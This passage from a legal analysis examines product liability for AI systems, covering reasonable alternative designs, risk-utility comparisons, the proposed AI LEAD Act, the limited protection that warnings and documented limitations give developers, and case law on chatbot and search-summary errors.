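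The claimant could also propose a speed-limited design, in which the system is unavailable at the speeds where it ignores stationary objects. Suppose people driving without the system in the same traffic would have 5 severe crashes into stopped vehicles and no false-braking crashes, and the software change costs $1 million a year. The total cost is $26 million a year, plus the value to drivers of the lost feature. The speed-limited design is better than the original if that value is below $35 million a year, or $70 per car in a fleet of 500,000.

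Many owners would pay more than $70 a year for cruise control on the highway, where they use it most. The carmaker could therefore win this comparison and still lose the one with the sensitive design, and a claimant needs only one alternative that is better than the product as sold. A narrower restriction might do better still, such as disabling the system only on stretches with a lane closure.

The table has no row for the warning in the manual because the 12 severe crashes happened to drivers who had the manual, so that figure already reflects any benefit from the warning. A warning can change the result only if a better one would have prevented some of those crashes at little cost.

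In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company for having weighed safety costs against lives before it sold the product. This is awkward for developers, because the legal test calls for the same calculation. Keeping no records would hardly help, since a developer would then have no evidence that the safer design was too costly.

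### What can serve as an alternative in machine learning

An alternative design for an AI system can be a better model, but it can also be a change to a setting, the hardware or the conditions under which people can use the system.

| Change | Example | Main cost | How a claimant could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | A filter flags posts with a risk score of 0.6 instead of 0.8 | More false positives | Run saved posts through the same model at the new setting |
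| Another sensor | A car checks its camera image against a laser sensor | Parts, and conflicting readings | Compare with cars that have the sensor |
| Retraining | The developer adds many Tagalog threats to the training data | Data, computing, new errors elsewhere | Train a new model and test it broadly |
| Restricted use | The driver cannot switch the system on where traffic crosses the road | Lost function | Count past crashes in the excluded conditions |
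| Confirmation step | An agent cannot send a payment until the user approves it | Delay, and users who approve without reading | Count the harmful actions that users would have seen first |

Except for retraining, these changes leave the trained model as it is. An expert can describe and test them much as an engineer would test a guard on a saw. O'Neill and Damsky describe a hypothetical case against a health insurer whose AI system automatically refuses to authorize an urgent heart procedure, and the patient then dies. They propose an alternative in which a human medical expert reviews high-risk cases. The patient's estate does not need to explain why the model refused, and it may never find out. The insurer would probably reply that human oversight already existed and that the system worked as intended.

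Restricting a feature can be an alternative design even if the feature is popular. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), which O'Neill and Damsky also discuss, a driver going more than 100 miles an hour caused a crash while using an app feature that recorded her speed. The Georgia Supreme Court let the victims' design claim proceed, holding that manufacturers must take reasonable care in choosing among alternative designs to reduce foreseeable risks. An obvious alternative was a feature that stopped working at driving speed. The claim was for negligence, but the comparison is the same.

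*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This suits cases about missing safeguards, because a judge can see whether an agent had a confirmation step, while nobody can determine a standard of care from a model's billions of parameters.

Claimants will most want to propose retraining the model as the safer design, but they will also find this alternative the hardest to prove. An engineer can calculate most of the consequences of moving a fuel tank. But a developer who adds training examples of overturned trucks changes numbers that the model also uses to recognize everything else, and cannot know the effect without training and testing the new model.

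The new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not. Sijie Yan and colleagues call these new errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old model misreads 500 of 10,000 test images and the retrained one misreads 400. The retrained model might have corrected 250 of the old errors and added 150 new ones. If the corrected images show trucks and many of the new errors involve cyclists, the drop of 100 errors does not show which model is safer.

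Under the Restatement's comments, an alternative design that would have prevented the claimant's harm is not enough if it would also have introduced other dangers as great or greater. If the claimant proposes retraining, the developer can therefore ask what else the new model would get wrong, and a claimant who does not have that model cannot answer.

The comments do not require a claimant to build a prototype, and an expert's testimony that a design was practical can be enough. This may not help much when the safer design is a retrained model, because a court may not trust an expert's prediction about a model that nobody has trained. Training one requires the original weights, the training data and perhaps computing power that costs more than the claim is worth. The claimant's best evidence will often be the developer's own experiments. If an internal version recognized stopped trucks and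 passed the other safety tests, but the developer did not release it because it ran too slowly, the only remaining dispute is over the value of speed.

### A human, a rival or the same system with one change?

The worked example compared the cruise system with modified versions of itself. A carmaker would rather compare it with an unaided human driver, and that comparison may favor the system. Suppose the fleet has 80 severe crashes in a year, and human drivers would have had 100 over the same miles. Suppose also that all of this advantage comes at lower speeds, and that 12 of the 80 crashes are the high-speed crashes into stopped vehicles, where human drivers would have had 5. The system is then safer on average but more than twice as dangerous to people beside a stopped car on a highway.

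The system has 80 severe crashes to human drivers' 100, so it passes if they are the standard. The sensitive design, which is the same system with one change, would have had 72, so the system fails by that comparison. If the best rival on the market has 85, the carmaker can also say it leads the industry.

Section 2(b) mainly compares the system as sold with the modified system. The Restatement's comments also treat competing designs already in use as relevant, since a rival that sells a safer version is strong evidence that the carmaker could have done so. The absence of a safer rival is weaker evidence that the carmaker could not have. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tug owners supplied them. He reasoned that a whole industry may lag in adopting an available device. If every carmaker's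 system ignores stopped trucks, that suggests the problem is hard but does not prove that leaving it unsolved was reasonable.

Scholars disagree about how much a product's good average safety record should excuse its failures in particular cases. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld proposed that a maker of fully automated vehicles should meet its design duty if testing before sale shows the vehicle to be at least twice as safe as a conventional one. The maker would also have to warn about the remaining risk. This rule would give companies a target they can plan for and avoid a trial over the software each time a vehicle that met the standard crashes. Without such a rule, litigation might delay vehicles that would save many lives.

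Ryan Abbott also uses human performance as a baseline but applies it differently. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he argued that once a supplier shows its autonomous system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the system's conduct under negligence rules instead of strict liability. The court would compare what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done. This approach rewards makers for replacing dangerous human drivers, but it may not excuse a crash into a fire truck that any attentive driver would have avoided.

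In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen and Philip Koopman argued that a computer driver should owe the same duty of care as a human one, and that the manufacturer should be answerable for breaches. A human driver who runs a red light still pays for the damage, even after thirty years of safe driving. In their view, a driving system's good overall safety record likewise does not excuse negligent behavior in a particular crash.

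Relying on the average is harder to justify when the failures are both clustered and known. The cruise system prevents 20 crashes overall, which benefits road users in general, but the 7 additional crashes at high speed fall largely on stranded motorists, police officers and tow-truck crews. These people get little of the benefit, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the trade-off. The carmaker could also reduce those crashes without giving up the advantage at lower speeds, so the average is little help in deciding whether it should have done so.

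Geistfeld's concern is stronger if fixing the cluster would worsen the average. If the only way to recognize stopped trucks were to use a model that missed more pedestrians, a court applying section 2(b) would have to count the extra pedestrian deaths as part of the alternative's burden. His proposal fits partial automation less well than full automation, because partial automation's safety record is partly due to the drivers who were watching the road.

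### Which year's technology?

A court judges an alternative design by what was feasible when the maker sold the product, as the commentary *Restatement Third, Torts* explains. Lawyers call this the state of the art, which can mean either what companies in the industry normally did or the safest design anyone could practically have made. The second, stricter meaning fits the risk-utility test better, because otherwise an industry could set its own legal standard by being slow to adopt safer designs.

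*Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980) shows that a case can depend on whether a safer design was available when the product was sold. Samuel Bailey was thrown from a boat when it hit a tree stump. The boat, still under power, circled back and killed him. His family argued that it should have had a switch to cut the engine when the operator fell out. The dealer replied that no such switch was on the market when it sold the boat, and the Supreme Court of Texas held that the jury could consider that evidence. The family could argue in response that the switch was a simple device that someone could have made earlier.

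Claimants in AI cases will often have a later model to point to. If the 2026 version of a driving system recognizes stopped trucks and the 2023 version did not, the new version shows that the task is possible, but not that the carmaker could have done it in 2023. The claimant has to look at how the improvement came about. The later model is strong evidence if the company used the same cameras and a method already available in 2023 but collected the right images only later, and weak evidence if the improvement came from a training method that nobody had invented in 2023. EU law similarly treats a better later product as insufficient proof on its own.

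It is harder for a developer to argue that a safer design was not yet possible when the design only required changes outside the model. In 2023, for example, a developer could already have asked users to confirm a payment or prevented drivers from using a system above a set speed. A claimant who was hurt by an older product will therefore often do better by pointing to one of these alternatives than by comparing the product to a newer model.

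Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence further limits what the jury can hear. It generally bars a claimant from proving negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a safety measure that the defendant took after the injury. The rule exists so that companies can repair dangerous products without creating evidence against themselves. A judge may still admit evidence of the measure for another purpose, such as proving that it was feasible, if the company disputes that.

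Suppose a carmaker sends out an update in April that makes its cars brake for stopped trucks. A driver injured in March generally cannot use the update to prove a defect. A driver injured in May whose car had not received the update can, because the carmaker released it before that injury. Most federal courts also allow evidence of changes made by someone other than the defendant, such as a corporate customer that added its own confirmation step to an AI agent.

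The exception for feasibility is narrow. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a case about a snow thrower, the manufacturer admitted that it could have fitted a safety device but argued that the disadvantages had outweighed the benefits. A federal appeals court held that this did not put feasibility in dispute, so the jury should not have heard that the company later fitted such devices. A carmaker could likewise concede that its cars could have braked for stopped trucks and argue only about false braking.

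State courts can have different rules. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California allowed evidence that a manufacturer had switched a gearbox from aluminum to a stronger iron after an accident. It held that the state's version of the rule did not apply to strict liability claims. The court thought a company selling thousands of vehicles was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk more lawsuits, just to avoid having the improvement used as evidence against it. That reasoning applies well to software companies, since one update can fix every copy in use.

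Frequent updates also make the date of sale harder to determine. A company that releases a new version each month might be distributing a new product each time, in which case each version would be compared with the methods available at its release. If courts instead use the date of the original sale, a developer could run the same service for years without being held to the methods it has since learned.

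### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would put much of this test into federal law for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and its full text is in the Congressional Record (2025). Courts still disagree about whether AI systems are products, and the bill would settle the question in federal law by treating them as products.

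A claimant who alleged a defective design would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The claimant would also have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks "at the time of sale or distribution," and that leaving it out made the system not reasonably safe. This is nearly word for word the rule in section 2(b). The bill also has the same exception for a manifestly unreasonable design, though Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not expressly define the term. The law firm traces parts of the bill to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group whose model laws tend to favor business. That may help explain why a bill meant to hold AI companies responsible contains a requirement that manufacturers like.

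The definition of "design" is the most useful part for a documented limitation because it covers a system's "intended or known material characteristics." A gap that the developer has described in a system card would therefore count as part of the design. The definition also covers the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning, and unexpected skills or behaviors. As under the EU directive, the fact that the model had learned the behavior would be no defense.

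Claimants would have other routes. A court could infer a defect without proof of what exactly was wrong if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, much as the EU directive presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction. The bill also allows a separate strict liability claim for a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse, even if the developer took all possible care. The alternative-design requirement refers only to the reasonable-care claim. Someone who cannot afford to prove that retraining would have worked might therefore rely on strict liability, although developers would surely argue that Congress did not mean to make the requirement so easy to avoid.

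Under the bill, a system that breaks a safety regulation would automatically be defective with respect to the risks that the regulation addresses, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favor. The defense lawyer who blogs as Bexis (2025) finds this biased, and more aggressive than the new EU directive, under which a breach only creates a presumption of defect. The imbalance is less odd than he suggests, because regulators usually set minimum standards and may not have considered the hazard that injured the claimant. He also objects to the bill's coverage of financial and reputational injury. Under the existing law that O'Neill and Damsky describe, a claimant who has lost only money usually has to sue for breach of contract.

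Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes writing new statutes for particular technologies. He argues that general tort law has adapted to earlier inventions and that early legislation tends to favor established companies and go out of date. The AI LEAD Act's design provisions are less open to this objection than most AI laws because they mainly restate a general rule. If courts came to apply section 2(b) to AI without the bill, the bill would mainly add a broad definition of design, a wider range of harms and access to federal court.

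The bill has not become law. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* has similar wording on a developer's duty to take reasonable care in design.

Hawley has since turned to a narrower proposal. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he said of AI agents at a Senate hearing on September 30 that "they're a product," and that the people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage. He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley had said his bill would cover reckless design. Recklessness is harder to prove than the omission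 of a safer design, because it usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. However, a system card that describes the risk would prove that the developer knew of it. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

The AI LEAD Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time, so another senator would have to reintroduce the bill.

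## Does telling users about the gap settle the matter?

For much of the twentieth century, many US courts could reject a claim about a product's design because the maker had given a clear warning or the danger was obvious. Most courts now treat a warning as one factor among several, and German courts and European safety rules likewise give safe design priority over warnings. Documenting a limitation still sometimes protects the maker, mainly when nobody could have removed the risk or when users can realistically follow the documentation.

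### From a complete answer to one factor

The best authority for a maker is comment j to section 402A, the 1965 Restatement rule on defective products, which is reprinted in Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case*. Under comment j, a seller who gives a warning may assume that users will read and heed it, and a product that carries such a warning and is "safe for use if it is followed" is not defective. A driver who always watches the road will brake for a stopped truck even if his car does not. An instruction in the manual to watch the road would therefore end most claims about partial driving automation under comment j. A notice to chatbot users to check every answer would have the same effect.

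An older rule did not require even a written warning if the danger was obvious. In *Campo v. Scofield* (1950), a man working on his son's farm was tipping a crate of onions into a topping machine when its steel rollers caught his hands, and surgeons had to amputate them. The machine had no guard, and the lever that stopped it was on a tractor about fifteen feet away. The New York Court of Appeals dismissed his claim without a trial. It held that manufacturers had only to avoid hidden defects, because the nature of a tool such as an axe or a buzz saw makes clear what injuries it can cause. Only the legislature, the court said, could impose a broader duty.

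The same court, the New York Court of Appeals, abandoned the rule 26 years later in *Micallef v. Miehle Co* (1976). Paul Micallef was operating a printing press when he saw a speck on the printing plate. He held a piece of plastic against the spinning cylinder to remove it, and the press pulled in his hand. He knew the risk, but stopping the press would have delayed the work by at least three hours. Printers throughout the industry cleaned the plate while it was running, and the manufacturer's own engineers had watched them do it. An expert testified that three kinds of guard were available and that none would have interfered with the work.

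The court held that a maker must avoid unreasonable risks in any use it can reasonably foresee, including unintended ones. The obviousness of the danger matters only in deciding whether the user took reasonable care. The judges quoted a Washington court's view that the law should discourage bad design "rather than encouraging it in its obvious form." The same objection applies to excusing an AI system's limitation because it is documented.

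Phillips, a torts scholar, sees a clear trend away from *Campo*, but makers still win some of these cases. A New York appeals court rejected the claim of a man who lost several fingers reaching into a running meat grinder for a piece of cheese, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Distributor's and Seller's Motions for Summary Judgment*. The court found that the danger was open and obvious and that his own actions were the sole cause of the injury.

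The Restatement (Third) rejects comment j outright. Under comment l to section 2, a maker must design out a risk if it can reasonably do so and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. The comment explains that a warning may not reach the people at risk, and that they may be inattentive or have too little reason to comply. It gives the example of a garbage truck with a sign beside its back step that tells workers, in large red letters, to keep their hands and feet away. The sign can't prevent a worker from losing his balance on the step while the truck is moving and catching his foot in the compactor.

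Much the same thing happened in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (Texas Supreme Court, 1998). Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. Goodrich had labeled the tire with a drawing of a worker being thrown into the air and an instruction never to combine those sizes. Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim, so he assumed the sizes matched. He also leaned over the tire while inflating it and used none of the safety equipment the label called for, though his employer had not provided a working mounting machine.

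His lawyers argued that a stronger steel bead, the part that grips the rim, would have kept the tire from exploding. They did not criticize the label. Competitors had been using such a bead since 1977, and Goodrich adopted it in 1991, a year after making this tire. The jury found the tire defective, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the finding and refused to follow comment j. The court said the warning was a factor for the jury to weigh, along with evidence that few people had reported accidents with tires carrying this label. The dissenting justices would have held that the label made the tire reasonably safe as a matter of law.

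Martinez did not know that he was doing what the label prohibited, and users of AI systems are often in the same position. A manual may prohibit using a system outside its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, but a driver who passes from one stretch of highway to another may be unable to tell that he has left that domain.

### Design first, then guard, then inform

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) set out the order of the steps a manufacturer must take in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). A driver said that the side airbags of his BMW had gone off when he hit a pothole or swerved onto the verge, injuring an artery in his neck and causing a stroke. The lower courts had rejected his claim, partly because sensors that might have prevented the misfire were costly and not the state of the art.

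In a case about airbags, the Bundesgerichtshof held that a manufacturer must first remove a danger through design, as far as that is technically possible and economically reasonable. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, industry practice does not set the standard, but an alternative design counts only if it is ready for series production. If no design can remove the risk, the manufacturer can rely on a warning only if the product's benefits justify selling it at all. It must then warn users about any danger that is not common knowledge. The court sent the case back for more findings, so it did not decide whether the airbags were defective.

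Safety engineers work in a similar order. ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, requires them first to make the machine inherently safe, then to add guards and other protective devices, and then to inform users about the remaining risks. Informing users may not replace the first two steps, because a warning sign works only if someone reads it, remembers it and obeys it at the right moment. A rounded edge protects everyone who touches it, and a guard works as long as nobody removes it.

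In a car with partial automation, the first step might be to make the feature unavailable on roads with cross traffic. The second might be to add a camera that checks whether the driver is looking ahead, and the third is to describe the limitation in the manual. A carmaker that relies mainly on the manual has started with the weakest of these measures.

The EU's AI Act applies the same sequence to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit. Under Article 9, a provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then mitigate and control the risks it cannot eliminate, and then inform the organizations that will use the system. Article 13 requires this information to include, among other things, the system's accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger people. Providers are therefore legally required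 to describe a limitation, but describing it does not release them from the duty to reduce the risk through design.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation published in July postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Both articles are in section 2 of the Act's third chapter, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3. Even then, the articles will not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, or to most chatbots and content filters, which are not high-risk under the Act.

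The same regulation added a prohibition that applies from December 2, 2026. According to Cooley, a provider may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this. A clause in the terms of use forbidding such images is unlikely to count as an adequate safeguard.

### Do people act on warnings?

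Comment j assumes that people read and heed warnings. That is doubtful for most products, and more so for one that nearly always works. If a car brakes correctly for 9,999 of every 10,000 stopped vehicles it approaches, a commuter who comes up behind 20 of them a day will see about one failure every 500 days of driving, and on all the other days he has reason to think the manual is too cautious.

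Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer and two other interventions in a study of 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures. Participants answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. The interventions reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally did not make people better at telling it from good advice. A warning that makes users trust all advice a little less may prevent some errors but cause others by leading users to reject good advice.

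The wording and placement of a warning also matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. A developer could cite this as evidence that warnings work, but the study tested doubt expressed in a particular answer, not a standing notice at the bottom of the screen.

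Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested successive models in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025) and found that the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025. Newer models may need fewer disclaimers because they make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are harder for a patient to spot.

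The driving studies are less favorable to warnings. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot over a month. The car reminded them to pay attention 3,858 times. The drivers soon learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but they also spent more time on other activities. The sample is small, but the study measured behavior on real roads, and it suggests that drivers can learn to respond to an alarm without paying more attention.

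*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) reports an earlier survey by the same institute of about 600 regular users of three such systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53 percent were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three companies tell drivers to supervise the system. The differences between the brands may partly reflect who buys them, but if a line in the manual determined what drivers believe, all three figures should be close to zero.

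The most telling experiment is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor and colleagues, several of whom worked at Volvo. On a test track, 76 people rode in the driver's seat of cars that drove themselves almost perfectly until a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as a typical manual asks, and some participants had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drove into the object while looking straight at it. They had expected the car to deal with it. The rate on a public road could be lower, because people on a test track may trust the researchers to keep them safe.

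Drivers may also forget a limitation they never encounter. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato and colleagues (2015) had fifteen people drive the same route ten times with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The drivers learned about the system's limits at the start but tended to forget the ones they never encountered. Most drivers never experience a rare and dangerous gap until it hurts someone, so they may have forgotten about it by then.

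A court could find that this research makes inattention easier to foresee, which gives a maker more reason to design for it. It could also find that the research weakens a common presumption in warning cases, that users would have heeded an adequate warning. That presumption usually helps claimants because they don't have to prove what they would have done. A claimant who argues that nobody reads manuals may therefore strengthen a claim about the design but weaken one about the warning.

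### Two rulings on AI text

Courts in Georgia and Munich have reached different conclusions about whether users' awareness of AI errors protects the company. The Georgia case was a defamation claim for damages, and the Munich case sought an order to stop a company from repeating falsehoods about two businesses. Neither case was about a product defect.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. It invented an accusation that radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl realized within 90 minutes that this was false. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccuracies, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

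*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the judge gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he had no damages to recover. The disclaimers mattered most to the first reason, which also rested on Riehl's experience of ChatGPT making things up. The judge also relied on unrebutted testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, cautions that the case was too weak to offer more than limited lessons. Tedone adds that the reasoning may be harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more.

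Disclaimers also work differently in defamation than in most accidents. A false accusation harms someone when readers believe it, so readers' skepticism protects the person accused. A driver who is skeptical of his car still has to brake in time to protect a pedestrian.

The Munich case began when Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The first source the summaries cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. In a judgment dated May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), treated the summaries as Google's own statements and prohibited it from repeating most of them. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports a maximum fine of €250,000 per violation.

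Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court was willing to assume this, but held that whoever makes a statement is not normally excused because others can disprove it. It borrowed a principle from press law, under which a newspaper is responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. The overview was complete on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

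*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on liability for AI text. But on June 1, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims because users understand AI overviews as summaries of other people's pages, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may address the broader question in an appeal from a court in Hamm.

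The Georgia and Munich rulings differ largely because their facts differed. Judge Cason considered one well-informed reader who had seen repeated warnings, while the Munich judges considered the ordinary public and a text that contained no warning. The Munich judges' point about usefulness applies far beyond search. A company that sells a product because it saves people effort can't easily argue that they should have done all the work anyway. Schneier (2026) makes a related argument in *AI and Liability*, that companies would have a reason to replace human writers and doctors if they could blame faulty AI for errors that would be actionable from a human.

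### When is a warning enough?

A warning is most likely to be enough when the risk is unavoidable. Comment k to section 402A covers products that nobody can make completely safe but that are worth having anyway. Its standard example is the rabies vaccine, which could cause severe side effects but prevented a disease that was almost always fatal. CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources* explains that such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives proper directions and warnings.

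AI developers would be stretching comment k's exception a long way if they argued that it should protect them all because every model has an error rate. The developer of a model that detects tumors may be right that no known method finds the last 2 percent, but it would also have to show that nothing outside the model, such as a second reading by a doctor, would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. The comment also does not protect a company that could have closed a gap but left it open to launch earlier.

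Expert users need less protection. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the Supreme Court of California held that a maker of air conditioning equipment did not have to warn a certified technician about a toxic gas, because people with his training should have known about it. Unnecessary warnings also make it harder for experts to notice the ones they need. A developer that sells a content filter to a company with its own testing team has a similar argument, at least about the warning. The argument is much weaker if the injured person is one of that company's users, who has neither the expertise nor the documentation.

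The last condition is that people can follow the instruction. A driver can follow "Do not tow more than two tons" by making one decision before setting off, with the information in front of him. To follow "Stay ready to take over at any moment," he has to stay vigilant for hours with nothing to do, which people find difficult however willing they are. Users can follow "Check every answer," but doing so may take longer than doing the task without the chatbot. The Bundesgerichtshof said that a warning has two purposes, to let users decide whether to accept a danger and to help them counter it. A warning about misfiring airbags could serve only the first, since a driver cannot do much about an airbag once he is on the road.

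A claim that a warning was defective can fail if the user did not read it. In a case about a car jack, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for General Motors because the user had noticed a yellow warning sticker but had not read it. Under Georgia law, that failure, not the sticker's wording, caused his injury. That rule does not prevent a claimant from arguing that the jack should have had a safer design.

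### Documentation as evidence of knowledge

After an accident, a documented limitation helps the claimant's lawyers prove that the maker knew of the danger, even if users never read it.

Much of the evidence against Goodrich was of this kind. In 1972 a trade association that included Goodrich's predecessor companies discussed mismatched tires and agreed to seek a cautionary statement for the association's documents. A 1976 test request recorded that a tire had burst where the engineers expected, and listed the test's purpose as producing evidence for lawsuits. In the German case, BMW had recalled an earlier model because its side airbags misfired. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the recall proved BMW knew of the general risk, and that believing new software had solved the problem was no defense.

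A developer's knowledge of a limitation does not by itself prove fault. The Goodrich jury added $11.5 million in punitive damages for gross negligence, but an appeals court struck them out for lack of evidence. In *Walters*, the judge held that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, since otherwise nobody could operate a language model. Her reasoning applies better to a general tendency to err than to a specific gap with a known remedy. A published test showing that one safeguard would have prevented most of a certain type of harm is considerably stronger evidence against a developer than a notice that its chatbot "can make mistakes", which proves very little.

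This is why people often worry that liability discourages candid model cards. Lawyers who defend companies have reason to share that worry. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, describe hypothetical AI cases in which claimants obtain records of internal debates, test data and early drafts of safety language, while disclaimers receive little attention at trial. A cautious lawyer might well advise a developer to replace precise failure rates with a vague sentence about possible inaccuracies.

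Disclosure may have declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scored AI companies on how much they publish about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. The researchers had changed the criteria, which may explain part of the fall. Companies also have reasons for secrecy other than liability, above all competition, and no study appears to isolate the effect of liability.

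The legal incentive to stay silent is weaker than it looks. A developer that conceals a known gap risks a failure-to-warn claim and perhaps punitive damages. It is also unlikely to keep the gap hidden, because claimants can usually obtain internal tests in a lawsuit, as they did from Goodrich. Under German law, the individual manufacturer's knowledge of a danger doesn't matter if the knowledge was available to the industry. The greater risk is that companies will stop testing for gaps, since there would then be no record to obtain. Not testing would also make it harder for them to show that they took reasonable care.

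One remedy is to keep safety records out of court, as US law already does for roads. States that want federal money to fix dangerous intersections must first identify them, and they feared that accident victims would use the lists to sue them. Congress therefore barred the use of such records in lawsuits, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). The Court read the protection narrowly, so records that another agency had collected for its own purposes could still be used. A similar rule for AI could protect test results that developers share with a regulator or with each other, without covering what they tell customers.

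Keeping model cards out of evidence may achieve less than supporters hope, as research on doctors' apologies suggests. Many states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not reduce malpractice suits, and that doctors who rarely performed surgery faced more suits under these laws. One explanation is that an apology alerts the patient to a mistake, which a lawyer can then prove by other means. Claimants could likewise use a model card to find other evidence of a flaw, even if the jury never sees the card.

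Lawmakers can also make disclosure compulsory, as Article 13 of the AI Act will for high-risk systems. A company then can't lawfully decide against disclosing, although it can still use vague wording. The EU product liability directive adds to the pressure with a presumption against makers that withhold evidence after an injury.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would reward disclosure. Developers that publish a model card and design specifications, and keep them up to date, would be immune from civil claims over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, except in cases of recklessness. For professional users, the bill would largely bring back comment j. It would give companies a strong reason to be candid, and professionals are better able than most people to act on what they read. But the patient whom a doctor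 treats with the system has not read the model card, and a developer could keep its immunity while leaving open a gap that it could have closed at little cost.

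## What do engineers call a defect when nothing has broken?

Engineers decide what counts as a defect in ordinary software by comparing the program with its written requirements. That comparison works badly for a trained model, so car engineers have added a separate standard for hazards in systems that work exactly as designed.

### Error, fault, failure, defect

The engineering association IEEE (2010) published the usual vocabulary in IEEE 1044, a standard for classifying software problems. Suppose a car's automatic braking should switch off above 62 mph, but a programmer types 26. Typing the wrong number is an error, a human action that produces an incorrect result. The wrong number in the program is a fault. When the car doesn't brake at 30 mph, that is a failure, because the system cannot perform a required function within its specified limits.

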